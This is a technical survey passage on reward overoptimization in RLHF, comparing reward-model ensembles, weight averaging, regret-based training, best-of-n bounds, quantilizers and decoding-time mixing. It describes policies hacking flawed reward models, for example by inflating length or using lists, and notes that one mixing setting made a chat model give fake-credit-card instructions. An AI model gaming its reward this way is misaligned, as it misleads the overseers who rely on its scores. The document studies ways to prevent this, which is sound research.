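Write r* for the true reward and r_low for the pessimistic estimate. If r*(x, y) ≥ r_low(x, y) for every response y that the policy can give, then

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r_low]

The proof only averages both sides of the inequality, so the policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, at any KL distance and with no penalty.

A second step compares policies. If training finds the policy π̂ that maximizes E[r_low], then for any other policy π′,

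E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π̂[r_low] ≥ E_π′[r_low] = E_π′[r*] − E_π′[r* − r_low]

Suppose r_low never overestimates the quality of a response, and π̂ is the policy that maximizes average r_low without a KL penalty. Then π̂ falls short of any other policy π′ by at most the average amount by which r_low underestimates the quality of π′'s responses. For example, if π′ was trained with a well-tuned KL penalty and r_low is on average 0.3 points too low on its responses, dropping the penalty lowers average quality by at most 0.3 points. An r_low of minus one million for every response would also meet the condition, but the guarantee would then be too loose to be useful.

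Under the worst-case rule, the condition holds for a response as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate it. Suppose each of five models overrates half of all responses, independently of the others. All five then overrate one response in 32, and training pushes the policy toward those responses. If the models tend to overrate the same responses, the fraction is larger.

### The experiment with and without a penalty

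Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In the main experiments, each proxy had 44 million parameters. They also ran a version with a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people.

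With best-of-n, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The mean rule overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it, even with PPO's clipping in place. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of true reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, stopping it took β = 0.2, which lowered true reward considerably. The ensemble therefore reduced the required penalty coefficient by about 95%, but PPO still needed a small penalty.

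Under noisy labels, the variance of the five reward models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, but only about 20% when it maximized the variance-penalized reward. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy on responses that the models scored similarly. Some overoptimization remained, so the models must have given some responses similar but wrong scores.

Random label flips are also a fairly mild test, because they don't push every model towards the same wrong preference, as a bias shared by most human labelers would.

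### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and more diverse reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

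All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, but they diverged once a policy optimized against one of them. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. For best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the win rate over the supervised policy was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the lowest score worked worst overall.

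Eisenstein and colleagues kept the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs and varied its weight. Ensembles with separate pretraining gave the best trade-off between reward and KL distance, and policies trained with them lost true reward only when the reward models were the smallest size. They measured true reward with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, showed more overoptimization.

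Even in the most diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Each of these changes raised the score from every model in the ensemble.

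For example, suppose the training data contain answers of 50 to 150 tokens, and quality rises by 0.01 points per token. Three reward models learn slopes of 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011. In reality, extra length stops helping at 200 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer is worth 2 points. The models give it 9, 10 and 11. The spread between their scores is ten times larger than at 100 tokens, but the lowest score is still 7 points too high. The variance-penalized rule would need λ = 12 to bring the score down to 2.

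Within the range of the data, the labels correct each model separately. Outside it, the models' scores depend on what they share, such as training examples, architecture and often pretrained weights, so r_low can exceed the true reward far from the data.

How cautious would a valid estimate have to be? In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues calculate the worst case when developers know only the reward model's average error ε on its training distribution:

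worst-case true value = proxy value − ε·C

Here C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in the data. If the average error is 0.01 and the policy always gives a response that makes up one in 1,000 of the data, C is 1,000 and the deduction is 10 points. The chi-squared penalty in χPO also grows with such ratios, but disagreement within an ensemble may not.

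According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual errors. They suspected that the models were too similar because all came from the same pretrained model.

Adding more models to an ensemble reduces their independent errors but not the bias that they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean approaches the policy trained on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. The independent errors shrink at a rate of 1/√n for n models. The proof also relies on the KL penalty, and its worst-case constant, exp(2R/β)/β, grows rapidly as the penalty's weight β decreases. When the largest reward R is 1, the constant is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at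 β = 0.1.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory and computation of a single model to score each response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring heads on one shared network and achieves a true reward similar to that of three full models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models, which leaves only one model to run.

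Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly. It works here because all the reward models start from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning doesn't move them far apart. When the weights of two such models are averaged in any proportion, the resulting model is at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies in the same proportion. Ramé and colleagues vary the learning rate, dropout, data order and starting checkpoint to make the models differ.

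"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" argues that averaging reward models' weights handles wrong labels better than averaging their scores. Each model memorizes wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights weakens the memorized part and preserves what the models have in common. Averaging the scores preserves much of the memorization. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that averaging scores still led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling when labels were noisy.

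On summarization, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging more models raised the peak in true reward and delayed the decline that followed. These comparisons varied the reward model but not the KL penalty, so they don't show that WARM can replace the penalty. WARM also can't combine separately pretrained models, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. And because it produces only one score, it provides no measure of disagreement between models that could be used to make a pessimistic estimate.

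### Other estimates of uncertainty

Newer methods try to measure uncertainty without relying on ensemble disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* learns which next tokens occur in the preference data and assigns the lowest possible value to any others. The proxy agreed with the true reward model on 75.9% of comparisons when the policy's response used only tokens that the data supported, but on only 58.1%, not far above chance, when the response contained an unsupported token.

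*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as a response's internal features move away from those of the supervised model's responses. Unlike ensemble disagreement, it keeps growing with distance even when reward models would all agree. A developer who used it without a KL term would still anchor the policy to the supervised model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to an ensemble of DPO-style models, but the formula for each implicit reward still includes the reference policy.

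*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to reweight GRPO's advantages, so that unreliable scores have less influence. It reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference datasets, which supports the new reward but doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but its experiments use simple grid worlds, where there is no language model to keep near a reference. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that most studies use one method of estimating uncertainty without systematically comparing it with others.

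### Guarding against regret

Training can also be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues argue that it should limit worst-case regret, which is the largest gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy across the reward functions that might be the true one.

Suppose a prompt has three responses with proxy scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the errors in these scores add up to at most δ = 1. To protect a policy's worst-case value, training maximizes

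(average proxy score) − δ·(probability of the most common response)

The worst case lowers the score of whichever response the policy gives most often, so the best defense is to spread out. Here the policy gives each of the top two responses half the time. To limit regret, training instead maximizes

(average proxy score) − max over i of (rᵢ − δ·πᵢ)

The worst case now raises the score of a good response that the policy underuses. The solution gives the top response 75% of the time and the second-ranked response 25% of the time.

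If the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret solution provably has at least as high a true reward as the worst-case solution. With accurate scores, the regret solution averages 1.875 and the worst-case solution 1.75. But if the first response is really worth only 1 point, the regret solution averages 1.125, below the worst-case solution's 1.25. Overoptimization often involves wrong rankings, so the theorem doesn't cover the most worrying cases.

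In practice, the method adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. Wang and colleagues tested it on a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The table gives each method's highest true reward, measured as a gain over the starting policy and averaged over five seeds.

| Method, all with β = 0 | Peak gain in true reward | KL distance at peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 1.20 | 27.2 |
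| GRPO, one reward model | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Behavior-supported regularization | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |

Both ensembles peaked lower than a single reward model. Coste and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared true reward at the end of training, where a method that only delays the decline looks good. A developer who already stops at the best checkpoint may gain less from an ensemble than their results suggest. The newer experiment is inconclusive, though, because its ensembles were baselines for a competing method and it tested only one small policy.

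The regret method also depends on a better measure of quality. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to estimate the initial size of the errors and to tune the remaining settings. A team with access to such a model could also use it for early stopping.

### Retraining the reward model

In the length example, a few comparisons between 200-token and 1,000-token answers would expose the mistake that all three models share. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons from the current policy restores the condition that the pessimistic guarantee requires for the answers the policy currently produces, but further training may lead the policy to new errors elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues still saw some overoptimization in their retraining runs, which also kept a very weak KL penalty.

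Ramé and colleagues note that labeling responses from a policy that keeps changing takes continuous human work and computation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes correcting the reward model for the shift in the policy. The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts an old example more heavily if the current policy is more likely to produce it than the old one was. This helps only while the old data resemble the new responses. At a KL distance of 5 nats, 46,000 weighted examples are equivalent to at most about 310 fresh ones. Weighting also cannot supply comparisons that are missing from the old data.

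*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) combines retraining with pessimism. In each round, its algorithm finds all the reward models that fit the preferences collected so far, then trains the policy to improve on the previous round's policy under the least favorable of those models. The paper proves a near-optimal bound on total regret, but only if the true reward is in the class of reward models it considers.

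An ensemble might reduce labeling costs by using disagreement among its members to identify the comparisons that would be most informative to label. Gleave and Irving tested this and found that choosing comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

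## What do best-of-n sampling and mixing with the reference guarantee?

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses from the unchanged reference policy and uses the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring one. This needs no KL penalty, and it limits how common any bad response can become, however wrong the reward model is. A developer who has already trained a model can also mix it with the reference policy at inference time, but the guarantees are weaker.

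### Why rare responses stay rare

Best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produces it. If the reference policy gives the response with probability p, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n·p

Best-of-n sampling cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The same limit applies to any set of responses, such as all those containing dangerous advice, even if the reward model scores them highest.

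The formula that Gao and colleagues used for the KL distance of best-of-n comes from ranking the reference policy's responses by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 to 1. The highest of n random ranks has density n·u^(n−1), so

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, the KL distance between best-of-n and the reference policy is 1.84 nats. If the reference policy gives a disastrous response once in a million tries, best-of-16 gives one at most 16 times in a million. Another policy at the same KL distance could give one 16.5% of the time, about 10,000 times as often as best-of-16.

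*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) proves that the formula for KL distance from the reference, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. If a prompt has only two equally likely responses, best-of-n returns the worse one only when every draw produces it. The true KL distance then never exceeds 0.69 nats, even though the formula grows without limit as n increases.

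If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)·δ. For n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is accurate for long, varied text but can be far too high for multiple-choice or one-word answers. It can also be used to convert a KL budget into a number of samples. In the earlier example based on the theorem of Aouad and colleagues, the preference data supported a budget of about 6.4 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 1,600.

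The n-fold limit is less reassuring when n is large or the reference policy is already bad. At n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million can be selected up to 5.8% of the time. At n = 16, a response that it gives 5% of the time can be selected up to 56% of the time. If the developer samples from a model that was itself trained with β = 0, the limit applies relative to that model, so any faults it has learned can become up to n times as common.

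Best-of-16 also requires writing and scoring 16 responses for every answer. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best continuation block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL with a tenth as many samples. But the limit on how much a response's probability can increase then applies to each block separately, and the factors multiply. With four samples for each of ten blocks, a one-in-a-million response whose probability is spread evenly over the blocks can reach a probability of 2.3%. With best-of-4 on whole responses, its probability would be at most four in a million.

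### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule with the same kind of limit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With q = 0.1, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the designers didn't think of.

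No policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. All the cost might come from a single action, so a policy that must be safe for every cost function can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within that cap by raising the highest-utility actions to the cap and dropping the rest.

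Best-of-n with n = 1/q has the same cap as the quantilizer but raises proxy reward less. With a cap of 16, the average response is at the 96.9th percentile of proxy reward for the quantilizer and the 94.1st for best-of-16. The two methods have the same limit on rare harms, but the quantilizer's KL distance is larger (2.77 nats against 1.84), so KL is evidently the wrong measure for that kind of safety.

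According to MIRI, quantilizers do badly when the base distribution's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility, and when decisions are repeated. With repeated decisions, the 1/q factors can multiply, as they do in block-by-block selection. The 1/q limit still holds if the harms of separate decisions add up, but a harm that depends on a particular sequence of actions can become far more likely.

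The guarantee is also useful only if the base distribution rarely causes harms that the reward overlooks. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people specifying a reward may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. A language model's base distribution comes from training on text, so its frequent mistakes may differ from the ones its developers would think of.

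### When more samples make the answer worse

The n-fold limit doesn't prevent overoptimization. The table applies best-of-n to the earlier example, where B is good and C exploits a flaw in the reward model.

| n | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
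| 64 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.95 | −0.42 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.85 | −1.77 |

At its peak, best-of-n achieves a much higher true reward here than the best KL-penalized policy, which reached 0.32. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of C's two-point lead over B has no effect, whereas the penalized policy exponentiates that gap. But with enough samples, C almost always appears among the draws and is selected.

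Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how large n can safely be. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, the error on the response it returns is at most ε·√n. Compared with a good policy π′ that has coverage coefficient C(π′), best-of-n then falls short in true reward by at most about

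R·C(π′)/n + ε·√n

where R is the largest possible reward, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term reflects the risk that none of the n draws is as good as a response from π′, and the second reflects errors in the reward model. With R = 1, C(π′) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.67 at n = 16, falls to 0.19 near n = 160, and is back up to 1.0 at n = 10,000. The paper constructs cases in which the loss really does grow as ε·√n.

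Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can miss the best achievable result. No method of selecting responses can guarantee a shortfall below about ε·√C(π′), which is 0.03 in this example. Best-of-n comes close to this bound if each response's probability under π′ is at most a moderate multiple of its probability under the reference policy, and n is slightly above that multiple. Otherwise, its shortfall can be much larger. In practice, nobody knows the ideal n for each prompt.

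Adding a safety filter doesn't necessarily make best-of-n sampling safe. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that a learned filter accepts some unsafe responses, and choosing the highest-scoring accepted response can amplify these errors. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, and a filter accepts all the safe ones and a tenth of the unsafe ones. Only about 0.1% of accepted responses are then unsafe. But if those score highest, the best of 16 accepted responses is unsafe about 1.6% of the time, compared with 1% for a single unfiltered response.

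### A sampler that stops trusting high scores

Huang and colleagues propose a sampler that draws responses from

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max( 0, (r(y) − t)/β )

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty, the same kind of penalty that χPO uses in training. Here the developer applies it without training anything. The sampler first draws n responses to estimate t. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each response with a probability proportional to (r(y) − t)/β, and returns the first one it accepts.

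With a chi-squared penalty, a response's probability grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially, and it can rise by a factor of at most R/β + 1. In the three-response example, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 has a true reward of −0.86. The optimal policy with a chi-squared penalty of β = 0.5 gives C only 6% of the time and has a true reward of 0.56. At β = 0.32, the chi-squared policy never gives A, and its true reward is 0.72.

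The sampler needs on the order of R/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor, while sampling from the KL-penalized optimum in the same way takes about e^(R/β) draws. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is roughly 10 draws compared with 22,000.

With enough draws, the sampler's shortfall is at most about

ε·√C(π′) + β·C(π′) + ε²/β

This guarantee doesn't depend on n, so extra samples can't push performance below a fixed floor, though they can reduce performance that starts above it. Setting β to ε/√C(π′) gives the best achievable guarantee, up to a constant. Developers don't know ε or C(π′), so they still have to tune β.

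In experiments, the pessimistic sampler mainly helped when the reward model was poor. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and compared best-of-8,192 with the sampler at its best β. On the GSM8K word problems with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to sampling once, while the sampler changed it by an amount within the error (up 0.9%). With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the sampler raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the sampler, because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at a very large value. They suggest that best-of-n still performed well because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, which is the case where their theory predicts it is nearly optimal.

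### Drawing from the top instead of taking the top

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-n on different grounds. It measures performance by win rate against the reference policy instead of average true reward, and measures the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of responses from the reference policy. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any selection method, up to a logarithmic factor.

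Best-of-n sampling still gets worse when n is too large. A suggested fix is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the method picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring responses. This is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/16. Drawing more responses makes the estimate of the top sixteenth more precise without making the selection more extreme. In the three-response example with M = 16, the true reward settles at 0.52 as the developer draws more responses. Choosing from the top 30% instead would raise it to 0.90, so tuning M matters.

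They also prove that the chi-squared sampler can have a far lower win rate than this method, no matter how well the developer tunes β. The two papers reach different conclusions because they use different measures of performance. A win rate counts a catastrophic response as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. That may be reasonable for comparing chatbots, but average true reward is the better standard if some failures are much worse than others.

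### Hedging at inference time

Developers can also make the choice less greedy with soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(s·score). At s = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as s grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, provide a method called HedgeTune for choosing s or n. It requires true-reward scores for a sample of responses, perhaps from a slower and stronger judge, but only once. For soft best-of-n, the best s is where the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected responses falls to zero, because beyond that point favoring higher scores no longer improves quality.

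Another method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses, μ + 1 on average. When proxy scores are evenly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized optimum with the same average proxy reward. By the same argument as for best-of-n, it makes no response more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the reference model.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of proxy reward and those in the top 1%. The share of good responses under best-of-n is then 11% at n = 1, 13% at n = 2, 9% at n = 7 and 63% at n = 100. A search for the turning point could stop at n = 2 and miss the later rise. The theorem holds if true reward rises and then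 falls only once as the proxy score increases, but developers should check the whole curve.

In a test with one prompt and 60,000 responses, the researchers made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at the same n. They then used 44-million-parameter reward models trained on noisy preference labels, as Coste and colleagues had, and tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward without the later decline. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting ignored the proxy. Hedging, like early stopping, works because it uses a second measure of quality.

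Other methods try to set how strongly selection relies on the proxy without such a measure. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) selects aggressively when the reward scores have a light tail and cautiously when they have a heavy one, which fits Kwa and colleagues' theorems on heavy tails. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimistic estimates to avoid responses unlike the reward model's training data, and reports that quality keeps improving as n grows.

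### Choosing between two models at random

Suppose a developer has a trained model π that may have drifted too far. The simplest way to mix it with the reference policy is to let π answer a fraction λ of prompts, chosen at random, and the reference policy answer the rest. KL divergence is convex, so

KL(mixture‖π_ref) ≤ λ·KL(π‖π_ref)

With λ = 0.1, a model 40 nats from the reference yields a mixture at most 4 nats away. But the mixture's chance of harm is

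λ·P_π(harm) + (1 − λ)·P_ref(harm)

which is at least λ times the trained model's. If π always gives a harmful response to some prompt, the mixture gives it at least 10% of the time, despite the modest KL distance. Average true reward is a weighted average too, so a random mixture can never beat the better of the two models. Its one advantage is cost, since only one model runs for each answer.

### Mixing log-probabilities

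Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mixes the models' log-probabilities instead. If π_β is the exact optimum for a KL penalty of weight β, its ratio to the reference policy is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that ratio to the power λ gives

π_ref·(π_β/π_ref)^λ ∝ π_ref·exp( r/(β/λ) )

This is the optimum for a penalty of weight β/λ, so after training the developer can strengthen the penalty by setting λ below 1 or weaken it by setting λ above 1.

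In the three-response example, the model trained with β = 0.5 gives C 59% of the time. Mixing its log-probabilities with the reference's at λ = 0.25 reproduces the β = 2 policy exactly. That policy gives C 4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.32. A random mixture of the two models with the same λ gives C 15% of the time and has a true reward of −0.01.

The equivalence holds only for whole responses, and sampling from the exact mixture would require normalizing over every possible text, which is infeasible. DeRa instead mixes the two models' logits (their scores for each possible next token) one token at a time. For λ below 1, this gives too much weight to openings that occasionally lead to a very high reward. Suppose a response starts with either X, which always earns a reward of 1, or Y, which earns 5 once in a hundred tries and otherwise 0, and the reference policy uses each half the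 time. If the model was trained with β = 1 and λ is 0.5, the exact mixture starts with Y 40% of the time, and the token-by-token version 49%.

The approximation worked well in Liu and colleagues' main test. They trained a summarization model with β = 0.1 and used λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. A PaLM 2 model compared summaries of 1,000 test posts, and the mixtures performed much like models retrained at each β. The mixtures indicated that the original penalty was too strong, and retraining confirmed this.

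Large values of λ caused problems in another task, rewriting arguments as prose. Setting λ = 2 reduced made-up content, but at λ = 5 the model copied its input and became incoherent. Moving back towards the reference can also undo safety training. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr-7B refused at λ = 1 but gave instructions at λ = 0, because the reference policy had not learned to refuse.

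Running both models doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a good β and then retraining at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to match the mixture's predictions, so only one model has to run.

### Why mixing cannot rescue a collapsed model

All the models in those summarization and rewriting tests were trained with a KL penalty. But if a model is trained with β = 0, β/λ is zero for every positive λ. If training has reached its optimum and the model always gives one response, every other response has a probability of zero. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the mixture also always gives that response for every positive λ, then jumps to the reference policy at λ = 0.

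Real models never give a response exactly zero probability, but the problem remains. Suppose training with β = 0 has raised C's probability to 99.9999% and left A and B in their original ratio. A small enough λ makes C rare again, but at every positive λ the mixture produces C more often than the reference policy does, without raising the ratio of B to A. Its true reward is therefore below the reference policy's. The trained model no longer contains the information that B is better than A, so mixing can't recover it.

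If a run stopped before collapsing, the differences between its other responses may still be useful, and mixing could then help. But the mixture would not generally match a model trained with any particular penalty, so the developer would have to choose λ by testing mixtures on an independent measure of quality.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging the two models' weights avoids having to run both models. WARP and similar methods average the weights of trained policies, much as WARM does for reward models. If two models differ only in the final linear layer, which turns internal features into logits, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their logits. This equivalence no longer holds when earlier layers differ, because those changes pass through nonlinear functions. No general theorem then ties the averaged model to a penalty of weight β/λ or bounds the probability of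 a harmful response.

Liu and colleagues tried averaging the models' weights as a version of DeRa that needs less compute. It worked, but less well than mixing the logits, which is consistent with earlier research on combining weights.
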